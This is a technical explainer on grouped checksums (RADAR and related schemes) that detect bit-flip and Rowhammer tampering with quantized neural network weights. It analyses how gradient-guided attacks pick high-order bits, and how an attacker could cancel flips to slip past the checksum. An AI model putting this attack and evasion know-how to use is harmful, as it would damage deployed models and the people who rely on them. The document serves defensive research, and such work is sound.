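# Grouped checksums over the high-order bits of neural network weights, with secret masking and interleaving

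## Why flipping a few high-order bits breaks a neural network

A neural network computes its answers from its weights, numbers that training fixes and that the computer reads from main memory whenever it runs the model. Someone who can change that memory can change the model's behaviour without altering its program or inputs. Grouped checksums defend against one form of this tampering, the flipping of individual bits. The operator divides each layer's weights into groups whose membership is secret, adds up the weights in each group, and keeps two or three bits of every sum in protected memory on the processor chip. Each time the computer loads the weights, it repeats the sums, sets every weight to zero in any group that doesn't match its stored bits, and continues running the model. The best-known version is *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021).

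The scheme uses only two bits to check several hundred weights. If tampering changed a group's sum at random, the check would miss the change about one time in four. The scheme can work because the most harmful flips are far from random, a result of how computers store small integers.

### Eight-bit weights and the top bit

Training usually produces weights as floating-point numbers. To save memory and time, engineers often quantize them, which means storing each weight as a small integer together with one scale for the whole layer. In the scheme that Rakin (2022), in *Exploration of Security and Privacy Challenges through Adversarial Weight Perturbation*, describes, the scale (or step) is the layer's largest weight divided by 127, and each weight becomes the nearest whole number of steps. The hardware holds that whole number in two's complement, the usual binary code for signed integers.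 With bits $b_7$ down to $b_0$, an 8-bit integer has the value

$$q = -128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + 16\,b_4 + 8\,b_3 + 4\,b_2 + 2\,b_1 + b_0 .$$

The most significant bit (MSB) is the only bit with a negative value, −128. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping its MSB gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. The weight goes from about 4% of the layer's largest value to about 97% of it, with the opposite sign. The same flip turns −5 into 123. Flipping the lowest bit of 5 gives 4, which would hardly affect the model.

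An MSB flip moves any weight by 128 steps. A weight of 100 becomes −28, which is smaller in magnitude, but a weight near zero lands near one end of the range. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so a term that contributed almost nothing can now dominate the sum. Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to this large jump, which feeds directly into the layer's ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

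The damage from a bit flip depends as much on which weight the attacker picks as on which bit. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. One stored bit in eight is a most significant bit, so about a dozen of those flips should have hit one. Yet 13 well-chosen flips, out of 93 million bits, cut the same model's accuracy to 0.1% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, which is no better than random guessing.

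### Rowhammer

Main memory is made of DRAM chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes every row of cells, typically at intervals of tens of milliseconds. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. In an effect called Rowhammer, a program opens the same rows so often between two refreshes that some cells in adjacent rows lose enough charge to change value. The program can therefore change data it has no permission to write, as long as it can use memory physically next to that data.

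Denser chips have made bits easier to flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory measurements in which the number of activations needed for a first flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, the low-power memory used in phones. Attackers still cannot flip any bit they choose, because few cells flip, and each chip has its own fixed pattern of where they are and which way they change. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 40 DDR4 modules in which the median was 33 flippable bits per million. Every flip therefore takes effort, and an attacker wants to do the most damage with the fewest flips.

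### The progressive bit-flip attack

The progressive bit-flip attack (PBFA) searches for those few bits. Rakin, He and Fan introduced it in 2019. It uses the gradient of the model's loss, as training does, but to increase the loss rather than reduce it. In each round, it finds the bit in each layer to which the loss is most sensitive, measures how much flipping each of these bits would raise the loss, and flips the one that would raise it most. The next round starts with the earlier flips in place.

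Such a search favors the top bit because, in two's complement, the sensitivity of the loss to bit $i$ of a weight is its sensitivity to the weight itself, multiplied by the step and by $2^i$. Within any one weight, the MSB therefore scores twice as high as the next bit and 128 times as high as the lowest. However, a stored 0 can only become a 1 and a stored 1 can only become a 0, so an MSB flip can only raise a negative weight or lower a positive one. If the loss would go up when a positive weight grows, the search has to look at lower bits.

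Rakin's dissertation lists how many flips PBFA needed to bring several 8-bit image classifiers close to chance accuracy, including 2 for MobileNet-V2, 3 for VGG-11 and 23 for ResNet-50. A larger network is not necessarily harder to break. VGG-11 has 132 million parameters by the dissertation's count, while ResNet-20, with 0.27 million, took 21 flips. For ResNet-18, the dissertation gives 24 flips and the 2019 paper gives 13, while Li and colleagues needed 10 to reach much the same accuracy, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of one or two dozen for that model.

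### Which bits and weights the attack hits

Before designing RADAR, Li and colleagues ran PBFA 100 times on each of two 8-bit models: ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny images in ten classes, and ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Each run flipped 10 bits, giving 1,000 flips per model, which they sorted by bit position and by the value of the weight before the flip.

| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
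|---|---|---|
| MSB flipped from 0 to 1 | 334 | 16 |
| MSB flipped from 1 to 0 | 666 | 897 |
| Any other bit | 0 | 87 |
| Weight between −128 and −32 | 85 | 16 |
| Weight between −32 and 0 | 595 | 860 |
| Weight between 0 and 32 | 249 | 76 |
| Weight between 32 and 127 | 71 | 27 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.15% | 69.79% |
| Accuracy after 5 flips | 40.72% | 5.66% |
| Accuracy after 10 flips | 18.01% | 0.18% |

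Li and colleagues write that PBFA "always" chooses the MSB. This is true of their ResNet-20 runs, but in ResNet-18, 87 of 1,000 flips hit other bits, which matters for a checksum designed around the MSB. The counts by weight range for ResNet-18 add up to 979, so 21 flips are missing. If those 21 hit negative weights, then 897 flips hit negative weights, exactly the number of MSB flips from 1 to 0. The other 103 would be the 16 MSB flips from 0 to 1 plus the 87 flips of other bits, so all 87 would have hit weights that were zero or positive. This is what one would expect from a search that mostly raises weights. Flipping the MSB of a positive weight lowers it, so the best remaining move is to flip a lower bit, most likely the one worth 64. Li and colleagues do not explain why upward changes should be so common in this model. A plausible reason is that the ReLU lets a large positive sum through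 but sets a large negative one to zero. ResNet-20 also favors upward changes, but only by two to one.

Most of the attacked weights were small. In ResNet-20, 844 of the 1,000 attacked weights lay between −32 and 32, as did 936 of the 979 recorded in ResNet-18. Flipping the MSB of such a weight gives it a magnitude of at least 96. These counts do not show whether the search prefers small weights, because most weights in a trained network lie close to zero anyway, and Li and colleagues do not give the share of all weights in each range. This hardly matters for the defence, because the original values were usually small either way, and zero is a tolerable replacement for a small value.

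The flips are also mostly spread out. Li and colleagues divided the layers into groups of $G$ weights and counted how often one round put two or more flips in the same group. This was rare for small groups, so a check that detects a single flip per group would nearly always be enough. As $G$ grew, shared groups became more common, and the increase was faster than proportional. If ten flips were spread uniformly at random over ResNet-20's roughly 270,000 weights, two of them would share a group of 64 in about one round in a hundred, and the chance would grow in proportion to $G$. The faster growth means that the chosen bits are not evenly scattered, which helps explain why RADAR builds its groups from weights that lie far apart in memory.

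### What the attacker knows and can reach

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and every weight, having learned them as an ordinary user or through side channels (leaks such as timing or electromagnetic emissions). The attacker has a small dataset resembling the training data, which is enough to compute gradients. Rakin's dissertation makes similar assumptions and adds that the attacker doesn't need the training settings or the full training and test sets. The attacker also knows that a checksum protects the weights.

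The defense relies on the attacker not knowing the secret key that decides each weight's sign in the sum or the rule that assigns weights to groups. The attacker can flip bits in DRAM but cannot write to the small SRAM on the processor chip, which holds the correct signatures, or take over the operating system's kernel. Li and colleagues justify the kernel assumption by noting that someone who controls the kernel could break the system anyway. They also assume that the attacker stops once accuracy has dropped sharply, and they exclude random flips as too weak to count as an attack.

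They considered only PBFA because it was, in their words, "the strongest adversarial weight attack technique to date", which was a reasonable position in 2021.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

The figures in the table are five years old and describe two small image classifiers, and the threat has changed since then. When Li and colleagues wrote, Rowhammer demonstrations against neural networks targeted the main memory of ordinary processors, but most large models run on graphics cards. GPUHammer, which Lin and colleagues published in July 2025, was the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. It produced only eight flips across four banks of memory, with error correction switched off. One flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. Those models stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which the dangerous bit is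 in the exponent, so the earlier calculation with 128 does not apply to them.

Error correction stopped that attack, and NVIDIA recommended it, but the protection held for only about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with error correction off, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. With error correction on, an A6000 still had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one crashed the card. The attack also gained administrator rights on the machine despite error correction, which exceeds what RADAR's threat model allows. NVIDIA responded with updated guidance, according to a 25 August notice to members of OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing. Newer main memory is also vulnerable. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) notes that the first attack on DDR5 succeeded on one module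 in ten, and that a later one flips bits reliably. It also cites work in which a single flip disabled a large language model.

Attackers have also changed what they target, which bears more directly on checksums. Abumandour and colleagues found that the most damaging flips in a quantized model are often outside the 8-bit weights. Quantized networks keep a few small sets of numbers at higher precision, such as the biases (constants added to each output) of image classifiers and the normalization weights of language models. Across six image classifiers, a random flip in a typical bias tensor changed the outputs, measured as a squared difference, 65 to 12,000 times as much as one in a typical 8-bit weight tensor. Their attack, CoarseHammer, targets these higher-precision numbers and can use a flip in any of their bits. It needs the model's architecture but no weight values, gradients or data.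 With flips placed ideally, it reduced each of ten models, four of them language models, to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run took no more than 24 flips.

This kind of attacker does not need the weight values that PBFA requires, and does not produce the pattern of flips that Li and colleagues measured. Earlier work had a reason to leave out biases. Rakin's dissertation, for instance, assumes that there are few enough of them to stay on the chip, where Rowhammer cannot flip them. But Abumandour and colleagues tested their attack on a machine running the common PyTorch software, where the biases were in ordinary DRAM along with everything else.

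## The two-bit signature of a group of weights

RADAR protects only the 8-bit weights, and its check on them starts from an ordinary sum. For each group of $G$ weights, the operator adds up the stored integers to get the group sum $M$ and keeps two bits of it:

$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2 .$$

The brackets $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ mean rounding down to a whole number, and "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. The two bits, written $S_A S_B$, are the group's signature. The operator computes a golden signature from the clean weights and keeps it in protected memory for comparison. The full scheme also applies a mask, which means that it negates a secret selection of the weights before adding them. The arithmetic in this section leaves the mask out.

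The two formulas can be written as one. Let $q = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor$. Then $\lfloor M/256 \rfloor = \lfloor q/2 \rfloor$, so $S_B$ is the last binary digit of $q$ and $S_A$ is the digit before it. Together they give

$$2S_A + S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 4 .$$

Adding 512 to $M$ adds 4 to $q$ and leaves the signature unchanged, so the signature depends only on the remainder of $M$ after division by 512. A 9-bit adder that discards overflow therefore gives the correct signature, although the exact sum of 512 weights can need 17 bits. The circuit widens each weight to nine bits by repeating its top bit, adds them all, and keeps the top two bits of the total. Li and colleagues describe this last step as bit truncation.

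The use of addition comes from data transmission. *The Effectiveness of Checksums for Embedded Control Networks* (Maxino and Koopman, 2009) compares how well several kinds of checksum detect transmission errors. Li and colleagues cite this paper and chose addition for its simplicity. A conventional checksum keeps the whole running total, usually 8, 16 or 32 bits, while RADAR keeps only the two bits that respond to MSB flips.

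### A worked example

The table shows a group of four weights (5, −12, 30 and −3) as stored and after each of three attacks. Each 9-bit total is split after its second digit.

| Flipped MSBs | Weights in memory | $M$ | 9-bit total | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −12, 30, −3 | 20 | 00 0010100 | 00 |
| 5 | −123, −12, 30, −3 | −108 | 11 0010100 | 11 |
| 5 and −12 | −123, 116, 30, −3 | 20 | 00 0010100 | 00 |
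| 5 and 30 | −123, −12, −98, −3 | −236 | 10 0010100 | 10 |

The golden signature is 00. The check catches the single flip, which gives 11, and the flips of 5 and 30, which give 10. It misses the flips of 5 and −12. One lowers $M$ by 128 and the other raises it by 128, so the sum is still 20 even though two of the four weights are badly wrong.

The last seven binary digits of the total are the same in every row because an MSB flip changes $M$ by exactly 128. Storing all nine bits would therefore catch no additional combinations of MSB flips.

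Rounding down matters when $M$ is negative. The sum −108 divided by 128 is about −0.84, which rounds down to −1 and gives the signature 11. Integer division in C and many other programming languages rounds toward zero. It would give 0 and the signature 00, so the software would miss a single flip that the scheme is designed to catch. Shifting the sum right by seven places while preserving its sign rounds correctly.

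### Flips of the most significant bit

More generally, suppose an attacker flips the MSBs of several weights in one group, $u$ of them from 1 to 0 and $v$ from 0 to 1. Each 1-to-0 flip adds 128 to $M$ and each 0-to-1 flip subtracts 128, so $q$ changes by exactly $u - v$. The signature stays the same only if $u - v$ is divisible by 4.

An odd number of MSB flips makes $u - v$ odd, which always changes $S_B$. $S_B$ alone therefore detects the most common case, a single flip in a group. Two flips in the same direction make $u - v$ equal to 2 or −2, which changes $S_A$ but not $S_B$. Two flips in opposite directions leave $M$ unchanged, so neither bit changes. Four flips go undetected if two go each way or all go the same way, but they change the signature if three go one way and one goes the other.

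An MSB flip raises a negative weight and lowers any other. Without the secret signs, two MSB flips in a group therefore cancel exactly when one of the weights is negative and the other is not. If flips were equally likely to raise or lower a weight, any even number of them would go undetected half the time.

PBFA's flips are less balanced than that. Based on the counts from Li and colleagues' runs, two MSB flips picked at random would go in opposite directions about 3% of the time in ResNet-18 and about 44% of the time in ResNet-20. $S_A$ should therefore catch nearly all pairs in ResNet-18 but only a little over half in ResNet-20. This estimate assumes that two flips in the same group have independent directions, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

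### Flips of lower bits

Flipping bit $b$ of a weight, where $b$ runs from 0 (the lowest bit) to 6 (the bit just below the MSB), raises or lowers $M$ by $2^b$. The signature changes only if this moves $M$ across a multiple of 128. In the example, $M$ is 20. Flipping bit 6 of −12 gives −76 and lowers the sum to −44, which crosses zero and changes the signature to 11. Flipping bit 6 of 30 gives 94 and raises the sum to 84, which is still between 0 and 128, so the check does not detect the flip.

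If the remainder of $M$ after division by 128 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 127, then an upward move of $2^b$ crosses a boundary for the highest $2^b$ of those values, and a downward move does so for the lowest $2^b$. Either way the chance of detection is

$$\frac{2^b}{128} = 2^{\,b-7},$$

or one half for bit 6, one quarter for bit 5, and under 1% for bit 0.

The assumption about the remainder is reasonable for large groups. If the weights were independent with a standard deviation of 20 steps, the sum of 512 of them would have a standard deviation of about 450, so it would spread over many multiples of 128. In a group of four or eight, the sum stays closer to zero, which is a boundary, so small flips would cross it somewhat more often than the formula predicts.

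Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) measured a similar check in *SANAI*. Design B, one of the paper's two hardware checker designs, adds 16 weights with secret signs to get a total $P$ and keeps the single bit $\lfloor (P+32)/64 \rfloor \bmod 2$. Its boundaries are 64 apart instead of 128, so the formula becomes $2^{b-6}$. The researchers injected 8,774 flips at each bit position.

| Flipped bit | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
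|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, predicted (%) | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Design B, predicted (%) | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Design B, measured (%) | 100 | 50.4 | 23.4 | 11.3 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The measured rates roughly halve from each bit to the next, as predicted. The rates for bits 4 and 3 are more than a percentage point below the prediction, slightly more than sampling error would explain, so the remainders were probably not perfectly uniform.

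Lower-bit flips can also hide an MSB flip. In the example, flipping the MSB of −12 adds 128 to the sum, and flipping bit 6 of −3 subtracts 64. The weights become 5, 116, 30 and −67, the sum is 84, and the signature is still 00. The signature is guaranteed to detect an odd number of MSB flips only when no other bit in the group changes.

### Choosing the modulus

Design B missed all 8,774 MSB flips. Its stored bit depends only on the remainder of $P + 32$ after division by 128, and an MSB flip raises or lowers $P$ by exactly 128, so the bit does not change.

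This divisor is the checksum's modulus. *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that an error escapes if and only if the modulus divides the change in the sum. The paper comes from a team at Facebook, separate from RADAR's, that was working on accidental memory errors. Flipping the MSB of an 8-bit weight changes the sum by 128, so a checksum whose modulus is a power of two up to 128 cannot detect the flip, however many bits it keeps. RADAR's modulus is 512, so MSB flips can escape only when their changes to the sum cancel or add up to a multiple of 512.

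Rahaman and colleagues tried two repairs to Design B. Doubling the step to 128 made it respond to MSB flips, but detection fell to 52% at bit 6 and 24% at bit 5, close to the 50% and 25% that the formula gives for RADAR. The larger step also doubled the distortion of the weights, because Design B hides its check bits inside them. An odd step still detected flips in lower bits but caught only about 21% of MSB flips, and it needed a division where the original used a shift. They left Design B as it was and made their other checker, which detects any single bit flip, the primary one. Keeping a second bit of $\lfloor (P+32)/64 \rfloor$ would also have removed the blind spot for MSB flips, because a change of two steps always alters that bit.

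The Facebook team chose 127 as the modulus because it is the largest odd number that a signed 8-bit integer can hold. Any odd modulus above 1 catches every single bit flip in a sum of integers, because a flip changes the sum by a power of two, and no odd number above 1 divides a power of two. A larger modulus also has fewer multiples that a random error could equal. But the team's check runs on the results of a matrix multiplication, where an input value multiplies the error in a weight. The check misses a flipped weight in a given row of results if that input is 0, 127 or 254, which are 3 of the 256 possible values.

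A remainder modulo 127 takes seven bits per group. The same rule also allows a modulus of 3, and the remainder of $M$ then fits in two bits. This remainder would change after any single flip in any bit, and after two MSB flips in the same direction, which move $M$ by 256. It would miss three MSB flips in the same direction, which move $M$ by 384, a multiple of 3, while RADAR catches them. Overall, it appears to detect more flips than RADAR's signature. But RADAR's weak response to low-order flips is partly an advantage, because RADAR sets the whole group to zero after a mismatch. A check that reacts to the lowest bit would throw away hundreds of good weights to remove an error of one step.

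### The optional third bit

Li and colleagues also describe a three-bit signature to detect attackers who avoid the MSB. The extra bit is $S_C = \lfloor M/64 \rfloor \bmod 2$, and the three bits together equal $\lfloor M/64 \rfloor \bmod 8$. Flipping bit 6 changes $M$ by 64, which always changes the signature. The boundaries are 64 apart instead of 128, so the chance of detecting a flip of bit 5 or below doubles. The third bit also detects the earlier trick of hiding an MSB flip behind one flip of bit 6, because the net change of 64 or 192 always changes the signature.

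They leave the third bit optional because it increases the stored signatures by half and they expect little benefit from it. On ResNet-20, an attacker restricted to bit 6 needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as 10 MSB flips. This is a good argument for attackers who deliberately avoid the MSB, but it doesn't cover PBFA on ResNet-18, which sometimes flipped other bits without trying to evade detection. If most of those were flips of bit 6, the two-bit signature would miss roughly half of them.

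The third bit does not help detect MSB flips that cancel. The signature still depends only on $M$ modulo 512, so it doesn't change when two MSBs flip in opposite directions or four flip in the same direction. Using the extra bit for $\lfloor M/512 \rfloor \bmod 2$ instead would detect the four flips but not the pair. Four MSB flips in one group should be rare enough that the extra bit is better used to detect flips in bit 6.

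### Parity compared with the truncated sum

An even cheaper check would be to combine the MSBs of a group with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. This needs no adder. To see how it relates to $S_B$, write $n$ for the number of weights in the group whose MSB is 1, and $L$ for the sum of the values in their lower seven bits. Then $M = L - 128n$, and

$$\lfloor M/128 \rfloor = \lfloor L/128 \rfloor - n .$$

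The parity check stores whether $n$ is odd, and $S_B$ stores whether $\lfloor L/128 \rfloor - n$ is odd. $S_B$ is therefore the parity bit, flipped when the lower seven bits carry an odd number of 128s into the top position. In the example, $n = 2$ and $L = 5 + 116 + 30 + 125 = 276$, so $\lfloor L/128 \rfloor = 2$ and both bits are 0.

Flipping any set of MSBs leaves $L$ unchanged, so it affects $S_B$ and the parity bit identically. The sum improves on parity because its carries make it somewhat sensitive to the lower bits and because $S_A$ in effect counts $n$ modulo 4 instead of modulo 2. Parity could also use a second bit, the XOR of all the bits in position 6. The table gives the chance that each check changes, under the same assumption about the remainder of $M$.

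| Flips in one group | XOR of the MSBs (1 bit) | XOR of bits 7 and 6 (2 bits) | RADAR (2 bits) | RADAR (3 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MSB | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Two MSBs, same direction | Never | Never | Always | Always |
| Two MSBs, opposite directions | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Three MSBs | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Four MSBs, three against one | Never | Never | Always | Always |
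| Four MSBs, any other split | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| One flip of bit 6 | Never | Always | 50% | Always |
| One flip of bit 5 | Never | Never | 25% | 50% |
| One flip of bit 0 | Never | Never | 0.8% | 1.6% |

With two bits each, XOR is certain to detect a flip of bit 6, while the sum detects pairs of flips in the same direction. For a model like ResNet-18, the better choice depends on the group size. Pairs are rare in small groups, so XOR might do slightly better there, but they become more common as groups grow, which favors the sum. The sum can also use secret signs, which have no effect on parity.

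The weakness in the top bit is an old problem. Plummer (1978) pointed out in *TCP Checksum Function Design* that ordinary two's complement addition lets an even number of 1s appear or disappear in the top position without changing the checksum, and that XOR has the same fault in every position. Addition has this fault because the adder discards the carry out of the top bit. TCP instead adds the carry back in at the lowest bit, which for byte-sized data amounts to using a modulus of 255 instead of 256. Koopman (2023), in *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms*, credits his earlier work with Maxino for finding that this makes the top bit less vulnerable. RADAR makes its adder one bit wider than the weights and keeps the extra bit as $S_A$.

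None of these sums can detect two equal changes in opposite directions, but a checksum that also depends on the order of the data can. Koopman describes one such checksum, the dual sum that Fletcher introduced around 1982. It keeps a running total of the data and a second running total of the first, which weights each value by its position, so opposite changes at different positions no longer cancel. The 16-bit version detects every two-bit error in up to 254 bytes of data. RADAR would need 16 bits per group instead of two to use it, and a group of 512 weights is about twice the 254-byte limit.

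Fletcher's sum was also designed to catch accidental errors. Koopman writes that checksum calculations are "inherently insecure" and suit only unintentional corruption. An attacker who knows the weights and the rule for adding them can work out in advance which flips will leave the result unchanged. If RADAR had no secrets, this would take almost no work. To hide a flip in one weight's MSB, the attacker would only have to flip the MSB of another weight of opposite sign in the same group. The second flip would take some hammering, but it would also help the attack, since it moves another weight by 128 steps. RADAR therefore hides from the attacker which weights share a group and which of them the mask negates.

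## How often attacks are detected

Papers on bit-flip defences report two kinds of detection rate. The flip detection rate is the share of flipped bits that lie in groups the check flags. The attack detection rate is the share of attacks in which the check flags at least one group. If an attacker flips ten bits in ten different groups and the check flags one of them, the flip detection rate is 10%, but the check has detected the attack.

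An operator who stops the model and reloads a clean copy needs only one flag, so the rate that matters is the share of attacks in which the check flags at least one flip. RADAR sets the flagged groups to zero and keeps running, so every flip it misses stays in the model. Li and colleagues therefore report mainly the flip detection rate, averaged over many attacks. This average does not determine the share of attacks detected. An average of seven flips in ten could mean that the check misses three flips in every attack, or that it misses 30 attacks in 100 completely and catches every flip in the rest.

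### The share of flips that RADAR detects

Li and colleagues ran PBFA 100 times with 10 flips per run, with and without interleaving, the step that forms each group from weights far apart in memory. They varied the group size $G$ from 4 to 64 on ResNet-20 and from 64 to 1,024 on ResNet-18. On ResNet-20 without interleaving, the check caught nearly all ten flips in the smallest groups but only about seven at $G = 64$. Interleaving improved detection for large groups. On ResNet-18 with interleaving, the check caught about 9.5 of the 10 flips even in large groups, and the paper's headline detection rate for this model is 96.1%.

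The earlier counts of which bits PBFA flips nearly reproduce the reported detection rate of 96.1%. Of the 1,000 flips in ResNet-18, 913 hit an MSB, and the signature always changes when a group contains one such flip and no other. If the remaining 87 all hit bit 6, the next bit down, where the two-bit signature detects half of all flips, the expected total is 913 + 43.5 flips, or about 95.7%. Reaching 96.1% would require detecting 48 of the 87 instead of 43 or 44, a difference well within chance. If the 87 flips had all hit bit 5, the expected total would be about 93.5%. The reported rate therefore fits the assumption that most of them hit bit 6, although Li and colleagues do not list the lower bits separately.

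By this calculation, almost no MSB flips cancel each other out, so smaller groups or better interleaving would hardly improve the result on ResNet-18. The optional third signature bit should improve it.

On ResNet-20, by contrast, all 1,000 recorded flips hit MSBs, so the check can miss them only when an even number fall in one group and cancel. They cancel half the time because the secret mask gives each weight a random sign in the sum. If PBFA's flips were spread evenly over the network, they would share groups so rarely at $G = 64$ that the check would miss only about 0.01 flips per run. It actually missed about three, because the flips cluster. Half of the flips in groups with an even number of flips escape, so about six of the ten flips per run must have been in such groups.

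Part of the clustering comes from small layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) found in *HASHTAG* that PBFA put no more than about five flips in the same layer on average. The first layer of ResNet-20 has only 432 weights, or seven groups of 64, and the next few have 2,304 weights each. If five of the ten flips landed at random in the first layer and five at random in the second, the check would miss about 1.2 flips per run. Even this generous assumption explains less than half of the loss in detection, so many flips must also lie close together within a layer.

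Two other papers also report flips that fall close together. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, list the flips from three attacks on the image classifier VGG-16, and two flips from one attack are only three weights apart. They had altered this network to attract flips to chosen neurons, so this is weak evidence about ordinary networks. Rahaman and colleagues tested an error-correcting code that can repair four wrong bits in a codeword, which covers a few dozen weights. When each codeword covered neighbouring weights, 500 PBFA flips left between 9 and 49 codewords with too many errors to repair. Secretly reordering the weights reduced this number to zero in five of six settings, and the largest number of errors in a codeword fell to two or three.

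Two errors are harmless to that code, but a checksum fails to detect them half the time. Interleaving separates flips that lie close together, but it cannot create more groups in a small layer. Javaheripi and Koushanfar give RADAR's flip detection rate on ResNet-20 as 97.5% at $G = 8$ with interleaving. If the flips were evenly scattered, the rate would be above 99.9%.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds ten flips in the opposite direction to cancel PBFA's ten in the checksum. On ResNet-20, the detection rate fell sharply without interleaving, but with interleaving it stayed close to the rate for PBFA alone.

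These tests let PBFA flip any bit, which real hardware may not allow. Liu and colleagues assume that DeepHammer, an earlier Rowhammer attack on neural networks, can flip only one bit in each 4-kilobyte page of memory. Under that limit, a group of neighbouring weights that fits inside one page could not contain two flips, so RADAR would catch every MSB flip without interleaving. Interleaving would make detection slightly worse because it groups weights from different pages. However, Rowhammer attacks have since become much more powerful, so a defender should not count on the limit.

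### The chance of missing a whole attack

The probability that RADAR flags nothing is easier to calculate, at least for randomly placed flips. Suppose an attacker flips the MSBs of $n$ random weights in a layer with $N$ groups. If $n$ is odd, some group must contain an odd number of flips, so the check always detects the attack. If $n$ is even, the attack goes undetected only when every affected group contains an even number of flips and the flips within each group cancel.

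When every group contains an even number of flips, it is possible to pair them off so that the two flips in each pair share a group. There are $(n-1)!! = (n-1)(n-3)\cdots 3 \cdot 1$ ways to divide $n$ flips into pairs. For any one of these pairings, the chance that both members of every pair share a group is $(1/N)^{n/2}$. Each pair then cancels with probability one half. Adding the probabilities for all the pairings gives

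$$P(\text{no group flagged}) \le \frac{(n-1)!!}{(2N)^{n/2}} .$$

This is an upper bound because it counts some cases more than once. For example, four flips in one group escape detection with probability one half, but the bound counts this case once for each of three pairings, adding one quarter each time, for a total of three quarters.

Li and colleagues flipped the MSBs of 10 random weights in a layer of 512 and repeated this a million times. Their results can be compared with the bound. The table also gives the exact probability for 10 distinct weights, calculated by counting all the ways to place them.

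| Group size | Number of groups | Upper bound | Exact probability | Reported by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 32 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The results agree to within a factor of about two. At $G = 32$, a million rounds should produce about 20 misses, and exactly ten would be unusually few, so the reported rates are probably rounded to powers of ten. At $G = 16$, a million rounds are barely enough to measure the rate, because a reported rate of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a single miss, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million.

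From this test, Li and colleagues conclude that full-size networks face an even smaller risk. The bound supports this for ten scattered flips, since ResNet-18 has about 22,000 groups at $G = 512$, which puts the bound below 10⁻²⁰. But the risk is much greater when the attacker needs only a few flips. For two flips the bound is $1/(2N)$, and PBFA broke MobileNet-V2, which has about 3.5 million weights, with two. With groups of 512, two random MSB flips in that network would go undetected in about one in 14,000 attacks. If both landed in its first layer, which has 864 weights and therefore two groups, they would go undetected about one time in four. Li and colleagues did not test MobileNet-V2, and groups of 512 are too large for such a small layer, but the example shows why an average over a large network can be misleading.

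An attacker who avoids the MSB needs about 30 flips of bit 6 on ResNet-20. If these fall in different groups, the chance that all of them escape detection is about one in a billion. However, roughly 15 of them would remain in the model after RADAR set the flagged groups to zero.

Independent measurements of RADAR are scarce. *Crossfire* (2025) reports that RADAR detected nearly all PBFA attacks on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, but that Crossfire's own defence detected more of the individual flips in most cases. *HASHTAG* compares its method with RADAR using results from the original RADAR paper rather than testing RADAR again.

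### Checking every group or only the sensitive layers

RADAR checks every group in every layer. Since PBFA concentrates its flips, a defence could work with less overhead by checking only the places that PBFA is likely to attack. *Concurrent Weight Encoding-based Detection for Bit-Flip Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Liu, Wen and Wang, 2020) proposes such a detector, which uses gradients to pick sensitive weights from a few layers. A small trained single-layer network turns these weights into a short code, which the detector compares with a stored code whenever the model runs.

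The detector is meant to react to PBFA but ignore random flips that do little harm. In Javaheripi and Koushanfar's comparison, it detected 96% of attacks on ResNet-20, with a false-positive rate of 12%. The false alarms presumably came from models with such random flips, since an unchanged model should always produce the same code.

HASHTAG computes an 8-bit signature from all the weights in a layer. It uses the Pearson hash, which relies on a table containing the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. The procedure XORs a running byte with the next weight, looks up the result in the table, and uses that entry as the new running byte. The running byte after the last weight is the signature. The weights enter in a secret order, so an attacker who knows the table still cannot calculate the signature.

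Every number appears in the table exactly once, so two different running bytes stay different as long as the remaining weights are the same. Changing one weight therefore always changes the signature, whichever bits the attacker flips. If the attacker changes two or more weights, a later change can undo an earlier one, with a probability of about 1 in 256. Javaheripi and Koushanfar confirmed this rate on a stream of 1,000 values with between 2 and 16 changes. An ordinary hash does not guarantee that a single change will be detected. In *Crossfire*'s tests, a digest of size 1 from the cryptographic hash Blake2b missed 0.66% of single flips, while a digest of size 2 missed none.

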